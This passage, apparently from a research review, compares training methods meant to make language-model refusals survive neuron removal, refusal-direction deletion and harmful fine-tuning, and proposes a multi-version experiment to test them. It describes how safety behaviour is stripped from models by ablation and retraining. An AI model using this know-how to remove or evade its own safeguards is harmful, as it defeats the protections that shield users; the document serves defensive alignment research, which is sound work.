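Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say gradual removal works better because sudden removal leaves little safe behaviour to build on and damages the model's general ability. Their results don't support the second reason very well, since the model trained with sudden removal did slightly better on both tests of general ability they report. They also give no figures for variation between runs. Doubling the length of training raised the score from 0.23 to 0.32, so a gap of less than 0.1 between two versions may not mean much.

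There is a further difficulty in calling the result spread. Let $M$ be the margin by which a model favours refusing, and let $s$ be the share of it that a given removal takes away. What remains is

$$(1-s)\,M .$$

If $M = 3$ and removal takes away a share $s = 0.8$, 0.6 is left. Halving $s$ to 0.4 raises this to 1.8, but so does tripling $M$ with $s$ unchanged. A model can therefore withstand removal because its refusals are better spread or because they are stronger. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say that they do not measure the density of safety directly. The improvement on reworded requests, which involve no change inside the network, suggests that at least part of the effect comes from stronger refusals.

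Stronger refusal carried over very little to harmless requests. The rate at which the models refused these requests rose from 2% to 4% for Gemma and stayed level or fell for the others. The test is lenient because training included other prompts from the same collection.

We know how well the method's safety persists only under changes made by hand. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the threats they consider, so they did not test whether retraining removes the new safety as easily as it removes the old safety.

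### Why random removal favours even contributions

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar method, Distributed Safety Alignment, which more explicitly pushes the network to spread safety across neurons. It first estimates how much switching off each feed-forward neuron would raise the loss on refusals. It then keeps the 8,000 most important neurons off throughout training and applies dropout to the rest, giving each a 15% chance of being off at any moment. The network learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones with these neurons off, and all of them are switched back on after training.

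The fixed mask alone could just move refusal from one small group of neurons to another. Xie and colleagues argue that dropout prevents this. Suppose neuron $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the refusal margin $r$. Dropout silences each neuron with probability $p$ and scales up the survivors by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the average margin at $r$ but makes it vary:

$$\text{Var}(\tilde r) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2 .$$

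Here $\tilde r$ is the margin with some neurons off. The refusal loss $\phi$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so a fall in the margin costs more than an equal rise saves. If its curvature is at least $\mu$ over the relevant range, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tilde r)] \;\ge\; \phi(r) + \frac{\mu p}{2(1-p)}\sum_j c_j^2 .$$

For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all contributions are equal. Dropout therefore penalises uneven contributions.

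To see the size of this penalty, suppose the margin $r$ is 3 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-r})$. Without dropout, the loss is 0.049 whether one neuron supplies the whole margin or 100 neurons supply 0.03 each. With 15% dropout, the average loss is still about 0.049 for the 100 neurons, but 0.129 for the single one, because its margin drops to zero 15% of the time. Increasing that neuron's contribution can't bring the average below 0.10, so reducing the loss further requires other neurons to contribute to the margin.

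The same sum of squares limits how much removing neurons can lower the margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, removing any $K$ neurons lowers it by at most $\sqrt{K\sum_j c_j^2}$. Xie and colleagues call this a local explanation and not a guarantee, because it treats each neuron's contribution as fixed, while in a real network that contribution depends on the outputs of earlier neurons.

Their results broadly fit the argument. After the removal of about 3,700 neurons, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, and the version trained with their method did so for 9. To degrade refusals by a set amount, they had to remove 183 neurons from the original and 8,004 from the new version. The new version's general ability did not suffer, and it still answered harmless requests after the removal. Checking harmless requests matters because a version that kept only 1,000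 neurons off during training gave no harmful answers after removal but answered just 32.5% of harmless requests.

However, a comparison within the same study weakens the case for redundancy. Models trained without the mask, without dropout, or without either gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers after removal. Plain fine-tuning on refusals therefore produced most of the fall from 279, without any pressure to spread safety across the network. Using the mask and dropout together reduced the figure to 9, a real but much smaller improvement.

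The argument also concerns neurons rather than directions in the residual stream. As in the two-block example, evenly spread contributions can all lie along one direction, and deleting it would remove them all. Qwen2.5-7B seems to be such a case. With its refusal direction deleted, it gave 299 harmful answers before the training and 289 after. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number fell from 133 to 17. All four models in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's study also became harder to change by deleting the refusal direction, but they did not include Qwen2.5-7B. Whether spreading safety over neurons also spreads it over directions may depend on the model.

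Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, applied dropout to attention heads. They first ranked the heads of four chat models by how strongly each wrote along the refusal direction. Switching off a modest number of the top-ranked heads, out of roughly a thousand, made the models much more harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, switching off each head in every layer with a probability of 50%. They ran harmless examples through the full network.

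After this training, harmfulness rose much more slowly as more heads were silenced. The original models gave harmful answers to four kinds of adversarial prompt between 38% and 100% of the time. After training, the rates were 2% or lower for three of the models and up to 21% for Qwen-2. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

Huang and colleagues compare their models mainly with the originals, not with models given the same fine-tuning without dropout. Plain fine-tuning achieved a lot in Xie and colleagues' study, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropout.

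### Whether spread needs a pressure of its own

| Method | What training supervises | Pressure to spread | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss at middle layers | The preferred answer, at the output and one or two other layers | Lower layers must manage without the upper ones | Not tested |
| RepNoise | Vectors and readouts for harmful text at every layer | Every layer must lose harmful information | Retraining on similar data, with some seeds |
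| TAR | Behaviour after simulated tampering | None; rewards persistence directly | Retraining, for somewhat longer than RepNoise |
| Addition by Subtraction | The preferred answer at the output, with safety neurons off | Other neurons must replace them | Removal of neurons and of the refusal direction |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | Refusals at the output, with a mask and dropout | Uneven contributions raise the loss | Removal of neurons; removal of the refusal direction in one of two models |
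| Attention head dropout | Refusals at the output, with half the heads off | Many different sets of heads must suffice | Removal of heads; adversarial prompts |

Safety seems to spread mainly when training rewards redundancy, though perhaps not only then, and an auxiliary preference loss may provide a weak reward of this kind.

An auxiliary loss does encourage redundancy to a limited extent. If the layers above $m$ added nothing to the residual stream, the vector after layer $m$ would reach the output matrix unchanged. A preference loss at layer $m$ that shares the output matrix is therefore the same as a preference loss at the output with all the layers above $m$ switched off. Kojima's losses at layers 11 and 22 amount to training the model to prefer the right answer with its top 21 or top 10 layers missing. The equivalence is weaker if the readout has its own weights, because it can then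 perform some of the computation that the missing layers would have done.

However, the auxiliary loss doesn't train the upper layers to work without the lower ones, or train neurons, heads or directions within the lower layers to back each other up. If one neuron at layer 5 supplies the whole preference, the loss at layer 11 is as low as if a hundred neurons supplied it together. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method and dropout both rule out that solution by removing the neuron.

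The robustness gained from ordinary training, without an explicit reward for spreading safety through the network, varied between experiments. Plain DPO made Gemma-2-2B only moderately more robust to neuron removal, while plain fine-tuning on refusals made Qwen2.5-7B almost as robust as the full method did. The models, data and measures all differ, and stronger safety behaviour could explain both results without any spread. Adding a pressure for redundancy improved robustness further in both studies, but it isn't always necessary for a large part of the gain. An auxiliary preference loss might also make refusals more robust, but a plain preference loss at the output could do about as well with the same amount of training.

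None of this establishes that spread protects against retraining. Someone who removes neurons has to find each one, so the task grows with the number of neurons involved. Gradient descent adjusts all of them at once. In a simple linear model, let the refusal margin be $M = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is neuron $j$'s activity on a harmful request and $w_j$ is its weight. A training step of size $\eta$ that works against refusal changes each weight by $-\eta x_j$, so the margin falls by

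$$\eta \sum_j x_j^2 .$$

The weights $w_j$ do not appear, so for the same activity, retraining erases the margin equally fast whether it comes from one weight or is spread across a thousand. A larger margin would last proportionally longer.

Real networks aren't linear, and training for redundancy may also change the neurons' activity, so the result could differ in practice. Retraining the redundant models, as Rosati and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether it does. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report doing this.

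## An experiment that would tell the readings apart

Retraining a model that learned its preferences partly at the middle layers would show how long those preferences last, but not why. To tell a changed representation from better regularisation, we also need to know which layers carry the preference and whether the output depends on those layers. Probes, causal tests and retraining each provide part of this evidence, though any of them can be misleading.

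### Information that a model doesn't use

A linear probe that succeeds on new examples shows that a layer's vectors contain some information about the labels, but it can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign random labels to words. We learn little about the layer from a probe that does equally well on random labels.

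Even a sound probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions), but removing the directions the probe used did not lower accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points.

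The gap also appears in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B as the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the model's vectors into thousands of features and removed a few at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they repeated the test with five seeds, at 10.5% against 5.9%.

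A probe can fail to find information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision transformers that count objects, some middle-layer vectors influenced the answer even though probes could barely recover the count from them.

A good readout at a supervised layer, such as Kojima's layer 22, is weaker evidence still, because training computed the loss there. The layer may not have gained any information. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that the vectors of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before any of the readouts tested expressed it. A readout uses only particular directions, so an auxiliary loss can improve it by aligning information the layer already has with those directions. One could check for this by fitting a fresh probe to layer 22 of a plain DPO model. If the probe ranks new preference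 pairs as well as the supervised readout does, the auxiliary loss probably changed the format of the information and not its content.

### Removing one part at a time

In a causal test, researchers change the network's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. They either remove something, such as a direction or an attention head, or swap in the activity from another prompt. A large effect is good evidence that the model uses what they changed, if an equally large random change has little effect.

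A small effect is harder to interpret, because another component may take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when a single attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes backup heads in GPT-2 that look unimportant until researchers also remove the heads they back up. In the same model, removing all 144 attention heads hurt performance on a name-completion task less than removing only the 26 heads known to perform it.

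*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such components oppose the main signal all along, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that their opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal. In tests on four chat models, a straight line fitted at three strengths of the signal predicted the effects at intermediate strengths fairly well. Removing a signal in stages is therefore better than removing it all at once.

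The experiment should also test layers together, because a preference that deep supervision had stored redundantly across layers might look unimportant in every single-layer test. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined 185 runs in which they swapped the activity of two attention layers. In 171 of them, the interaction they had predicted between the layers was over ten times more visible when they changed both at once than when they changed one at a time.

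### Counting the steps until refusals fail

A retraining test measures persistence directly by counting the training steps or examples it takes for a model to lose a behaviour. Tests of the unmodified model can't replace it. For example, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a Llama 3.2-3B model trained to become unsafe after an update on harmless data. Its safety stayed well below the original level even after hundreds of further training steps.

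Chance differences between runs can easily be mistaken for differences in persistence. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same harmless instructions, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of this spread came from randomness in the answers themselves. The choice of data mattered much more, as fine-tuning did far less damage when they replaced the human-written answers with the model's own.

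The result can also depend on when retraining stops. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), safety can hold for several steps and then fail quickly, so two models might look equally robust after five steps and very different after ten. The test should therefore measure safety throughout retraining. The models should also start with equally strong preferences, because a larger refusal margin lasts longer regardless of what produced it.

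### Reasoning heads and refusals

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, combined probes with a causal test to find out whether refusals depend on reasoning. They trained one probe per attention head to tell correct answers to common-sense questions from incorrect ones. They then switched off the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes in the first 11 layers by setting those heads' weights to zero.

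| Model | Common-sense accuracy | Safe responses to test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Hu and colleagues infer that safety tuning is superficial. They think the models refuse by recognising patterns, without understanding why a request is harmful, and are therefore vulnerable to requests that disguise their purpose.

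The result supports the narrower conclusion that these models can refuse plainly harmful requests without those heads. The paper reports that probes in the first 11 layers scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would score. With 300 test examples, about a tenth of heads that carried no relevant information would score above 54% by luck, so the selection may have been partly arbitrary. The paper does not report switching off the same number of other heads for comparison. The safety scores were also near the maximum, so a substantial loss of refusal margin might not show. A better test would use requests whose harm becomes clear only after some reasoning.

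Their remedy trains a model to explain its decision before answering, then applies separate DPO losses to the explanation and the answer, giving more weight to whichever part differs more in harmfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate across many disguises fell from 39.0% to 0.8% with their method and to 1.0% with ordinary DPO, which used no explanations. The gap was larger on Llama-2-7B, where the rate was 3.4% with their method and 9.1% with ordinary DPO. Explanations may help, but in the newer model, ordinary preference training removed nearly all of the weakness they attribute to a lack of reasoning.

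### Values and the style they come with

A preference could depend on the middle layers, survive retraining and still be a preference for formal language. Testing for deep values in the everyday sense requires data in which the value appears without its usual style, as in the Deep Value Benchmark of Ashkinaze and colleagues.

The benchmark takes its values from W. D. Ross's moral duties and Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, and pairs them with styles that crowdworkers had judged superficial. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value after the styles are swapped.

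The average score of 0.30 hardly changed with the number of examples. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, and their reasoning often mentioned the style. Telling them explicitly to follow the value raised it to 0.33. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The score varied by value, from well below average for fidelity to 0.51 for tradition.

The examples fit the value and the style equally well, so a model that follows the style hasn't made a logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They leave open whether training can teach a model to follow the value.

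### Five ways to train one model

Nobody has run this proposed experiment. It starts from a 32-layer model with about 8 billion parameters that can follow instructions but has had no safety tuning, because such tuning would already have determined which layers refusal depends on. Each version of the model then learns from the same preference pairs through LoRA.

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
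| Plain | DPO at the output | Baseline |
| Supervised | DPO at the output and at layers 11 and 22, through the frozen output matrix | The method under test |
| Regularised | DPO at the output with dropout or weight decay, tuned to match the supervised version's accuracy on held-out pairs | Shows what ordinary regularisation achieves |
| Scrambled | Same as supervised, but with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of the pairs for the auxiliary losses | Separates the effect of the preference from that of extra gradient |
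| Redundant | DPO at the output while safety neurons are off, as in *Addition by Subtraction* | Shows whether the tests can detect redundancy |

In the scrambled version, learning the real preference can't lower the auxiliary loss, so that loss's gradient would stay large after the supervised version's had shrunk. Rescaling it at every step to match the size of the supervised version's gradient would remove this difference.

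Kojima's weight of 0.1 for the auxiliary losses may be too small to produce a clear effect. In the two-block model described earlier, that weight raised the early block's share of the preference only from 50% to 55%. A weight of 0.5 would raise it to 72%, with only a slightly smaller total margin, so it would be worth training the supervised and scrambled versions at both weights.

LoRA makes one causal test simple, because everything that the model learned from the preference pairs is in corrections that researchers can switch off layer by layer. Let $M_{\text{both}}$ be the average held-out margin, $\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)$, with all corrections on. Let $M_{\text{low}}$ be the margin with only those in layers 1 to 22 on, and $M_{\text{high}}$ the margin with only those in layers 23 to 32 on. With all corrections off, the model equals its reference copy and the margin is zero. The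 interaction between the two groups of layers is then

$$I = M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{low}} - M_{\text{high}} .$$

Suppose $M_{\text{both}}$ is 3 and either group alone gives 2.5. Switching off one group lowers $M$ by only 0.5, so both look unimportant, but $I = -2$ shows that either group can largely make up for the loss of the other. If either group alone gives 0.5, then $I = 2$ and the groups depend on each other.

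This test locates the weights that matter but not the features. To find out whether refusals depend on a representation at layer 22, researchers could find the refusal direction there using Arditi and colleagues' method, remove it in stages, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. They should repeat this with the corrections above layer 22 switched off, in case those layers compensate for the removal.

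For the retraining test, the experimenters would start each version from a checkpoint with the same average refusal margin. They would merge the corrections into the model and train all its weights on Alpaca, then repeat the test from the same starting point with 100 harmful examples. Refusals can collapse within a few steps, so they should measure the refusal rate after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps. They could summarise the results as the number of steps until the refusal rate has halved.

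Finally, some of the preference pairs would adapt the Deep Value Benchmark to training. The preferred response would always follow the chosen value but would use the chosen style in only 90% of pairs, so the data would slightly favour the value, unlike in the original benchmark. Half the training runs would reverse the styles, so that an existing bias towards formal language cancels out. The score would be how often the model ranks the response with the chosen value higher in new pairs with the styles swapped.

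### How many prompts and seeds

Kojima's win rate of 52.5% over plain DPO is a useful target for the size of the experiment. The earlier estimate of about 3,100 prompts comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.525 \times 0.475}}{0.525 - 0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 3{,}140 .$$

That is nearly 80 times Kojima's 40. The calculation assumes no ties. If the judge declares a tie on 20% of prompts and the 52.5% applies only to the rest, the number rises to about 3,925.

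These prompts would tell us only whether one trained model beats another. To draw a conclusion about the method, we need several pairs of models trained with different seeds. If the true win rate varies between pairs with standard deviation $\tau$, and a judge compares each pair on $n$ fresh prompts, the number of pairs must be at least

$$S = \frac{\tau^2 + 0.25/n}{(0.025/2.80)^2} .$$

| Standard deviation between pairs | Pairs needed, 1,000 prompts each | Pairs needed, 3,140 prompts each |
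|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 percentage point | 5 | 3 |
| 2 percentage points | 9 | 7 |
| 3 percentage points | 15 | 13 |

We don't know $\tau$ for intermediate preference losses, so a pilot would have to estimate it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement in an AI agent takes nine runs per agent, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. That figure measures variation between runs of the same agent, and separately trained models could differ more. A reasonable plan would be nine pairs with 1,000 prompts each, plus a few extra pairs because the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed when there are few seeds.

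In safety tests, comparing the trained models before retraining is inefficient if they rarely give harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that it takes 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 prompts, would detect it less than a fifth of the time. Retraining moves the rates towards 50%, where differences between models are likely to be larger. About 390 requests per model are enough to tell a refusal rate of 50% from one of 40%, although results will still vary between seeds.

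### Which results would support which reading

| Conclusion | Performance on new preference pairs | Switching off layers and removing directions | Retraining from equal margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimisation | Supervised learns faster, but plain catches up with more steps | Supervised resembles plain | No difference |
| Better regularisation | Supervised beats plain without fitting the training pairs better | Supervised resembles regularised | Supervised resembles regularised |
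| Changed representation | Better, equal or worse | Output depends more on the lower layers in supervised than in plain, regularised or scrambled | Any result |
| Changed representation that lasts | Better, equal or worse | Same as for changed representation | Supervised keeps refusing for longer than plain, regularised and scrambled |
| None of these | No difference | Only the readouts at layers 11 and 22 differ | No difference |

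If the supervised version followed the value more often than the regularised one in the value test, its preferences would be deeper in the everyday sense, even if their layer depth and persistence were unchanged. If the two scored equally but both beat the plain version, regularisation would be enough to explain the improvement.

If the random targets in the scrambled version helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from disturbing the lower layers during training rather than from teaching them the preference. That would be regularisation, even if dropout and weight decay did not reproduce it.

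The redundant version guards against reading too much into a null result. If removing neurons damaged it as easily as the plain version, either the redundancy training had failed or the test was too insensitive, so finding no difference between the supervised and plain versions would mean little. If the redundant version withstood removal but lost its refusals as fast as the plain version during retraining, that would be evidence that spreading refusals across more neurons does not make them harder to train away.

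Measuring the win rate takes thousands of judged answers and does the least to distinguish the three readings, since a true rate of 52.5% would be compatible with all of them. Researchers on a small budget should drop that comparison first and keep the layer-switching and retraining tests, with as many seeds as possible.
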